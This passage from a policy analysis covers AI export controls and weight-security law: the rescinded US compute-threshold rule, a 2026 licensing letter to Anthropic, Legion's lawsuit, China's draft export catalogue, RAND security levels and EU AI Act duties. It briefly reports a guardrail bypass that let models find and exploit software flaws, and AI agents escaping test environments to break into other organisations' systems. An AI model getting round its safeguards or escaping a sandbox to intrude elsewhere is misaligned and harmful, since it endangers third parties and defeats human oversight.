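- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every route to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through one of these routes within six months, the operator had to replace it with a narrow, secured API.
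- Nobody who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a restricted country could enter the data centre unescorted.

The six-month test is strict. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, which someone could copy in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out data faster than that, so its operator would have needed the secured API.

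Companies from the United States and the listed allies could let their permanent foreign employees work with the weights without a licence. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used chips under American export control. BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside the listed countries wanted to train a model above the threshold, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

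The rule put no new restrictions on API access to models. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using the best American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

### Models built on published weights

BIS left published weights out of the rule because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It cited benefits to small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. It also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

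A company could fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without needing a licence, up to a limit. The limit was the larger of two numbers:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and N ÷ 4

N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. For example, if a company downloads the most capable published model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and N is also 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance is 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

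| Stage | Extra operations in this stage | Extra operations in total | Licence needed to export the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 0 | 0 | No |
| First fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Second fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

The company has 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations left. If it goes over the allowance, the whole model comes under the rule, because the original training alone exceeds 10²⁶. It could still avoid needing a licence by publishing the new weights.

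This result depends on N, which the rule defines by the most efficient published training methods, not simply by the compute that the original developer used. If a more efficient team could have matched the model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would fall to 4 × 10²⁵ and the second round of fine-tuning would make the model subject to licensing. The second round stays within the allowance only if N is at least 1.8 × 10²⁶.

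A simpler reading in the National Law Review uses a quarter of the operations actually used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The company in the example would be safe on that reading. The introduction to the rule gives the fixed minimum as 2 × 10²⁵ instead of the 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the rule itself, but the difference does not affect this example. A careful company could have asked BIS to classify its model before sending the weights abroad.

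### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS expected companies to comply from 15 May 2025. That month, under a new administration, it announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to the National Law Review, BIS did not remove the text from the federal regulations and could have resumed enforcing it without notice.

Through most of 2026, the regulation therefore required a company to get a licence before storing a large model's weights in Brazil, although the department had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the requirement. In May 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded that this announcement was a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. BIS had sent a draft replacement for the regulation to the White House for review in February, but withdrew it in March.

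On 15 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, mainly about remote use of advanced chips, that formally rescinds the 2025 framework. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule takes effect only when it is published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. That had not happened by 18 November.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

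Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a few days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on the market. His letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because BIS uses it to inform one company that particular exports need a licence.

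According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, the reported reason was a warning from an American company to senior officials. The company said researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails that could let a user get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic announced that it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

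The letter gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS regulations also let the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, but Anthropic brought that model back on 1 July with additional safeguards. In July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

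On the day of the second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It said it had told the government who the partners were.

### Why treating API access as an export was new

The 2025 rule restricted the movement of model weights but not access through APIs, because a foreign customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights.

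BIS had taken the same view of cloud software for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and according to Mondaq, companies widely rely on them.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. According to WilmerHale, BIS itself had pressed for the bill, which had still not become law in mid-November. That support would weaken any government claim that BIS already had this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

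The letter also treated the models as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown believes the department had never done before. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. A blueprint for a missile engine fits this definition, but the letter didn't identify anything that Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use.

The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, such as Russia, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreigner. That includes people with no obvious link to those countries' military intelligence, such as a Canadian employee of an American law firm.

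BIS could have made a narrower argument based on the export control list, which already covers technology for developing "intrusion software" but exempts disclosing vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. If a model gives a foreign user working attack code, that answer might count as controlled technology. This would make some outputs exports but would not affect ordinary use of the API. Mayer Brown suggests that the government may have been trying to address these offensive abilities without claiming authority over AI models in general.

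### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argues that the directive goes beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

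The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of the law that normally lets courts overturn unreasonable agency decisions. A challenger therefore has a stronger case arguing that the department had no power to make the decision, as Legion does. The old advisory opinions and the pending bill support this argument. The government can reply that those opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

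The Next Web and Mondaq describe Legion's claims but report no ruling. Fable 5 became available again eight days after the filing, so the government may be able to argue that there is nothing left to decide. If the court agrees, it could dismiss *Legion LegalTech v. United States* without ruling on whether API access is an export.

### A published threshold or a letter to one firm

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter to Anthropic |
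|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Developers could estimate their compute before training | No developer could tell in advance what would bring a letter |
| Speed | Four months from publication to the compliance date | Anthropic switched the models off in response |
| Precision | Every closed model over the threshold, with exceptions | Two named models, but every foreign user |
| Review | Published text and public comments | Unpublished letter, challenged in court by a customer |

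The letter was much faster, which matters in some emergencies. A compute threshold can't account for a newly discovered way around a model's guardrails, because the discovery doesn't change the model's training compute. 4E091 would not have helped in June even if BIS had been enforcing it, because foreign customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's service and never received the weights.

But officials either wrote the letter without finding out whether Anthropic could carry it out as intended, or knew it couldn't and went ahead anyway. A few days of private discussion about nationality checks might have kept the models available to Americans. Public comment tends to reveal such practical problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 67 comments on the 2025 rule, though that interim rule also took effect before anyone outside government could comment.

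Letters also make it hard for other companies to learn what the law is. In April 2025 BIS sent one to Nvidia requiring licences for sales of its H20 chip to China. The National Law Review reports that the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, in which the company announced a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed that July without any public document from the government.

The published rule was less predictable in practice than it appears in the table. Developers had months to plan for 4E091, and then the government abandoned it by press release. Publishing a rule helps a company only if the government follows the text or changes it openly.

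On balance, a published rule is better for ordinary licensing, though a letter is defensible as a short emergency measure. Mayer Brown points to a compromise already available to BIS, a temporary category on the control list called 0Y521. Officials could use it to publish the technical features that worry them, so every developer would know whether its next model was likely to need a licence.

### Penalties under the Export Control Reform Act

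The Export Control Reform Act sets the same penalties for breaking a published rule and for ignoring a letter. The maximum civil penalty per violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $300,000 in 2018, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $374,474 in January 2025. BIS can also revoke a company's licences and ban it from exporting.

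Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The penalties for breaking the Justice Department's rule on bulk data are similar.

For an API, the maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If each customer's access were a separate export, a company that kept serving 1,000 foreign customers could face civil penalties of about $374 million, even if each customer paid very little. Anthropic gave technical reasons for its worldwide shutdown, but the risk of such a large penalty would make any company cautious about relying on imperfect nationality checks.

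The value of a transfer of weights may be hard to establish. A company that copies a model to its own foreign subsidiary charges nothing, although training the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If BIS valued the transfer at zero, the company would pay at most the fixed amount, which is trivial for a leading developer. The threat of losing its right to export would deter it far more.

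### Exports that customs officers never see

Weights, data and API responses don't pass through customs, so controlling their export depends heavily on a company's own record-keeping and access controls. SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

Deciding what the law covers is also difficult. The international standards that SIPRI examines generally control software that is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology that is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. Countries interpret these tests differently.

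The tests work better for specialised material. SIPRI points out that developers select, label and structure training data for a purpose, which becomes easier to see as the work goes on. Radar recordings that an arms company has labelled to train a missile's guidance system are clearly connected to a weapon. A chatbot's weights are much harder to describe as "required" for any one weapon, even if they would help with many.

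4E091 avoided this problem for weights because BIS had to show only how much compute had gone into training a model, not what the model was for. SIPRI recommends similar list entries with technical parameters, but wants countries to agree on them. It is also concerned with particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, which a compute threshold would not identify. 4E091 did not cover specialised datasets, which remained subject to the older tests.

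The rule would have made weights only slightly easier to track. Annual security assessments and warnings to cloud companies would have helped BIS track weights held by firms that wanted to comply, but a firm that secretly copied its weights to a server abroad would still have left no customs record.

API access is easier to monitor because every request reaches the host, but the host sees only an account and an internet address. Neither reveals the user's citizenship, which determined whether the June letter applied. A licence for named organisations, such as the exemption in the second letter, is more practical because the host can verify each organisation once.

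SIPRI also warns that controls on every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The June shutdown involved only two models from one company, but it cut off all of their customers.

### Foreign models a few months behind

Export controls are much less effective when buyers can get similar models elsewhere. China is the main alternative source, and many of its best models have open weights. The National Law Review reports two comparisons by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's evaluator of AI models. In May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

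On 16 July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. The result suggests that an American lead can be short. It doesn't show that Kimi K3 could do what worried the government about Fable 5, because a coding leaderboard doesn't measure the ability to find and exploit security flaws.

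BIS acknowledged in 2025 that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective, and it wrote an exemption meant to grow as open models improved. A closed model needed no licence if its training took fewer than N operations, the same N that set the allowance for fine-tuning. BIS explained that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download.

The exemption might not have worked that way, because it compared the operations used to train models rather than the models' abilities. For example, an efficient Chinese developer might publish a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations that is as capable as a closed American model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. N would be at most 8 × 10²⁵, so the American developer would still need a licence to export weights no more capable than those anyone could download. Testing both models and comparing their capabilities would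 avoid this problem, but the developer would no longer know before training whether its model would need a licence.

The rule also could not have restricted the Chinese weights. It covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, but it exempted any model once its developer published the weights.

A lead of six to eight months can still be worth protecting because it gives software companies time to fix flaws, which is also why Anthropic's short list for Mythos Preview made sense at first. This argument supports a temporary control on the most dangerous abilities more strongly than a control on general use of the model. It also supports giving foreign defenders early access, since companies in allied countries run much of the same software. The first letter cut off those defenders along with everyone else.

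The controls also have a commercial cost. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. By mid-2026 Chinese models already handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to many developers' models. The June letter does not explain that share, because low prices and open weights had been attracting users for more than a year.

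Customers who switch to a downloaded model such as GLM-5.2 also move out of reach of the checks that an American host can make.

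## China's draft export rules for models trained on sensitive data

China may soon restrict exports of its own models. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to a catalogue of technologies whose export from China is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of these additions concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

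Two of the draft's entries depend on a model's training data. A company could not export a large model that it had trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. If it had used "important data" instead, it would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these rules could apply even if the data never left China, because the weights can cross the border without the data. Other rules cover sending the data itself abroad.

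The draft would therefore cover derived models, but only when someone transfers them out of China. It would not cover misuse within the country.

### Core data and important data

Chinese law grades data by their importance to the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a wider category. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the cyberspace regulator defines them as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

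Both definitions classify data by its importance to the state, whereas the proposed pathogen tiers classify it by what a model could learn from it. Measurements of how a virus spreads might count as important data because a leak could threaten public safety. A detailed survey of a port might also count, though a model would learn nothing from it about making a weapon.

Companies may also struggle to tell which of their data qualify. Only some industries have detailed rules for identifying important data, and the car industry is furthest ahead, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The provincial internet regulator's (江苏省互联网信息办公室) *中国（江苏）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）* requires companies in Jiangsu's free-trade zone to identify and declare important data themselves and to cooperate with inspections. A biotechnology company could therefore have to classify its own laboratory records before it knew whether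 it could sell its model abroad.

### The 0.1% exception

The draft has two exceptions for models trained on important data. One applies if anyone can lawfully obtain the data in public. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer also meets three conditions, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal summarise:

- The data did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned.
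- The developer took the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce the important data in its outputs.

The 0.1% limit favours large general-purpose models. A developer with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could include 15 billion tokens of important data, while the developer of a specialised model trained on 10 billion tokens could include only 10 million. The first developer could even add the second one's entire dataset to its corpus, because those tokens would make up only about 0.07% of the total, even if all of them were important data.

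A small share of training data can still affect what a model learns, as Maiwald and colleagues found when they removed only 0.11% of their protein data. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered language models on text equal to about 0.06% of the original training data, it didn't restore the missing knowledge. Neither result supports using 0.1% as a general threshold between harmless and harmful shares of data.

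A developer could also get under the limit by adding irrelevant data. Suppose a 10-billion-token dataset contains 100 million tokens of important data, or 1%. Adding 90 billion tokens of ordinary text would cut the share to 0.1%. Training a model with one billion weights on the added text would take about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations and cost roughly $1,800 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use.

The condition on research ability is meant to stop developers from relying on the percentage alone. But it would be very hard for specialised models to meet, because developers normally add specialised data to improve a model in that field. Most of these models would need a licence unless their data were public. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, could argue that a tiny share of its corpus made no substantial difference.

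The share of important data in a model's training also depends on how officials count it. If a developer fine-tunes a general model on 10 billion tokens of important data, those tokens might be 0.07% of all the model's training data but 100% of the fine-tuning data. Repetition also changes the share. Five billion tokens are 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but if training passes over them four times and over everything else once, they account for about 0.13% of what the model processes.

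The word "large" could matter even more. Neither Jincheng Tongda & Neal nor *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, gives a minimum size for the models in the data entries. If officials exclude small scientific models, the rule will miss the models for which controlling the data matters most.

### How an inspector could check

An inspector can't work out the share from a file of weights, which doesn't list the training documents. The company would have to hand over its list of datasets, the number of tokens it took from each and its training logs. An inspector could ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of every dataset before training starts, which would reveal later changes to the files but not a dataset that the company left off the list.

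Reproduction is easier to test, because the inspector can prompt the model and compare its answers with the original records. Even if nothing matches, the model may still hold records that a better prompt would reveal.

To test whether important data improved a model's research ability, someone would need to train a second version without that data. This is affordable for many specialised models, including the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained. For a leading chatbot, the comparison could mean repeating the whole training run, so officials would probably have to rely on smaller experiments or the developer's own claims.

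Derived models complicate this further. A company could train one model on important data, use it to write a large synthetic dataset, and train a second model on that dataset for export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe no rule for deciding whether the second model was "trained on" important data, whereas the American weights rule had a formula for distillation.

### Compute, size and rank

Other entries ignore the training data and look at how large or capable the model is. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

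- at least 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in the abandoned American entry ECCN 4E091
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export

Core technology covers the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for making it train or run more efficiently. The exceptions for important data don't apply to core technology, so a model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence even if all its training data were harmless.

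ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compared the tests with models available on 20 October. It found no released Chinese model estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest estimates were around 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights.

The two tests give different results because many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, it would need about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights for every token would need about 7 trillion.

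Counting weights therefore suits Chinese models better than counting operations, though a developer could avoid the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. A fixed limit also becomes outdated as models grow. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, so a size that looks exceptional now may soon be ordinary.

The top-ten test would not become outdated in the same way, because there will always be ten leading models, but it is much harder to apply. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. These measures often produce different rankings, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on use alone. A developer might also sign a contract while its model ranked eleventh and need a licence by the time it delivered the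 weights.

Rank may be the only one of the three tests that a specialised model could meet. A small medical model would have far fewer than 2 trillion weights but could be among the ten best at reading scans. Whether it then needed a licence would again depend on how officials interpreted "large model".

### Rules for single technologies in the same draft

Alongside these tests, the draft has many entries that name one technology. The table gives a selection.

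| Entry | What triggers it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data | Training data | Ban |
| Large models trained on important data | Training data | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | Compute, size or rank | Licence |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Function, performance and ability to attack sensitive systems | Ban |
| AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Performance and intended use | Ban |
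| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Function and benchmark results | Licence |
| Detection of AI-generated media | Function, with accuracy and recall of at least 98% | Licence |
| Translation between Chinese and minority languages | Function and performance | Licence |

Combining the two approaches makes sense because each can cover models that the other misses. A small model trained on public code could write malicious software without using important data or meeting any test of size or rank. An entry for malicious code can cover that model. But officials have to foresee each dangerous use before they can write such an entry, whereas the data and compute tests can cover uses that nobody has thought of.

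The draft would ban the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions. According to the National Law Review (2026), none of the exceptions for other biomedical exports would apply. The ban concerns laboratory technology, so it might not cover a model that predicted which changes to make. Control of such a model might depend on whether its training data counted as important.

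Preventing misuse is also only one of the draft's purposes. ChinaTalk divides the AI entries into those that mainly protect Chinese intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, but it has used the catalogue in commercial disputes before. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. Some entries, such as those for chip design, make more sense as a way to protect an industry than as a way to protect against dangerous AI.

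### Open release, API access and servers abroad

The technology news site IT之家 (2026) published in full the ministry's answers on how the rules would apply to different ways of reaching foreign users. How they would apply depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the export rules for large models |
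| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside those rules, though "lightweight" has no definition |
| Weights moved to the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence |
| First open release of the weights | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |

The draft rules let Chinese companies keep selling API access to foreign customers while the weights stay in China, which is the opposite of what the American government demanded in its June letter to Anthropic. The location of the weights matters more than what the customer sees, so a company that moves restricted weights to Singapore needs a licence even if its customers there use only an API. Updates may raise the same issue, as Mondaq describes a dispute over whether each new model version sent to a machine already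 abroad is another export.

These arrangements apply only to restricted models. A model trained on core data would get no automatic licence, and its developer could not lawfully publish its weights. In its reassurance about APIs, the ministry also mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners API access to a model trained on core data.

Automatic approval for open releases is hard to reconcile with the controls on important data. A company would need an ordinary licence to give one foreign hospital a model trained on such data, but it might get automatic approval to post the same weights for everyone, after which the rules would no longer cover them. The stricter requirement would apply to the transfer with the lower risk of misuse, because the hospital could at least sign a contract and keep the file secure.

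The ministries could still fix this, since they haven't settled who would qualify for automatic licences or how the procedure would work. They could require the developer of any model trained on important data to pass a full review before release. As the draft stands, industrial policy better explains its lenient treatment of open models, since the ministry says it wants to support an open-source AI ecosystem.

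The exclusion for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish models early. ChinaTalk notes that a company could keep a model outside the rules by publishing it before they become final.

### Registration before export

One part of Announcement 48 already applies. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register the export with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and includes exports that had begun but not finished by that date. Four events trigger it:

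- A company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by authorising a customer to use model weights.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign person or company.
- The ministry specifies some other situation.

Exporters must decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology. The National Law Review explains that registration is a notice, not a request for permission, so exporters still need any licence that existing rules require.

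According to ChinaTalk, the draft rules would let Chinese authorities require an export licence for a change of owner like the sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and believes the government wants better information before it decides what to license. On the form, exporters give the recipient, the final use and the technology's secrecy grade. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may mean open releases or code shared within a corporate group. If companies answered honestly, officials would learn how many plan to move weights abroad, but they would learn less about companies that wrongly decide the catalogue doesn't cover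 them.

### Penalties and the road to a final text

China's regulations on technology imports and exports, last revised in 2020, set the penalties. Exporting a banned technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can be a crime such as smuggling, illegal business activity or leaking state secrets. In less serious cases, the Ministry of Commerce can warn the exporter, confiscate its illegal gains and fine it one to five times that amount. A company that earned 2 million yuan from an unlicensed sale of weights could lose that money and pay up to 10 million yuan more. A developer that gave its weights away might face no fine, because the fine is a multiple of the gains.

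These penalties apply to technologies in the catalogue, which does not yet include the 40 proposed additions. It is not clear that they would apply to a company that only failed to register one of those additions.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. This is only weak evidence that they were not final by then, because the article's wording suggests the firm wrote it during the consultation.

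商务部's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) set a deadline of 28 January 2023 for comments on an earlier revision, and the ministry published the final catalogue almost 11 months later, on 21 December. At the same pace, the current revision would become final around October 2027, but one precedent is a poor basis for a forecast, and the government may regard AI as more urgent.

The text may also change. The 2022 draft proposed seven new entries, but its final version had four. *因时而变*, by the lawyers 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), reports that the ministry narrowed or clarified some entries on advanced technology after comments from industry. That final version took effect on the day it was published, so developers who wait for the final version of the current draft may have no time to prepare.

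## Legal duties to protect model weights from theft

China's draft and the abandoned American weights rule mainly cover transfers that developers choose to make. A developer could comply with either and still lose its weights to a hacker or a departing employee. The European Union and California now legally require some developers to protect their weights, and New York will from January 2027.

### Five levels of security

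Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. They defined each level by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should be able to stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, has published a summary under the same title.

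| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection against theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in 2026 for AI data centres, says only that SL5 defences "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

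It is hard to find out which level any developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers don't state their levels publicly, and gave a personal estimate instead. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, but that developers would probably move the weights entirely into data centres.

Some developers have published their security aims. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard for Claude Opus 4 that was meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that made the company a priority target. This standard is close to RAND's SL3 but aims for less protection against insiders. Such aims are poor evidence of actual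 security unless someone outside the company checks whether they are met, as the American weights rule would have required every year.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds. The European Commission can also designate general-purpose models below the EU threshold as having systemic risk.

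The provider of such a model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. The provider must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that put such models on the European market.

The Act doesn't define adequate protection. A Code of Practice written by independent experts gives more detail, and the Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but Article 55 still applied to it.

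Under the Code's security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to:

- state which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing
- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and control access to them
- check the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights
- test their defences and bring in outside reviewers where their own expertise falls short
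- report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning about it.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the protection has to last for the model's whole lifecycle. It therefore starts before release, when the public may not know the model exists.

Signatories still have a lot of freedom in choosing their security goal. The Code's minimum list of attackers resembles the one for RAND's SL3, but the Code doesn't require any RAND level. Each company must decide whether its model is dangerous enough to need protection from state attackers, and regulators will have to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

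### Weights that anyone may download

Publishing a model under an open licence exempts its developer from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already made the same distinction. The developer of a very large open-weight model must still assess and reduce its risks before release, and protect the weights until then.

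The Code's security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This exemption compares the models' capabilities directly, unlike the one in the American weights rule.

The exemption could shorten the commitment considerably. If the best open-weight models stay six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, a closed model might qualify within a year of release. But an open model can be better overall and still worse at one dangerous task, such as finding software flaws. A regulator should therefore compare the two models on the abilities that matter for misuse before letting a developer relax its security.

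The Act also does not require developers to secure smaller specialised models. Training the largest ESM3 protein model took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and a model that handles only proteins would probably not count as general-purpose. The developer has never released this model's weights, but Article 55 does not require it to protect them from theft. The developer of a small model trained on the most restricted pathogen data would also have no duty to secure its weights, unless the terms of access to the data imposed one.

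### Fines and the first requests for information

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

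The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, although withdrawal would not affect a stolen copy.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday.

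According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers how they protected models against physical, human and AI-related risks, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It has not named these developers. The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some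 from the press.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The article relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty.

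These incidents raise a legal question that also affects theft, although no weights were stolen in them. The Act has exemptions for research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If it doesn't apply to models still under development, the Commission could not enforce Article 55 when weights are stolen before release. KultureGeek notes the counterargument that Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks arising from a model's development. That reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since unreleased weights may be a company's most valuable.

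### California and New York

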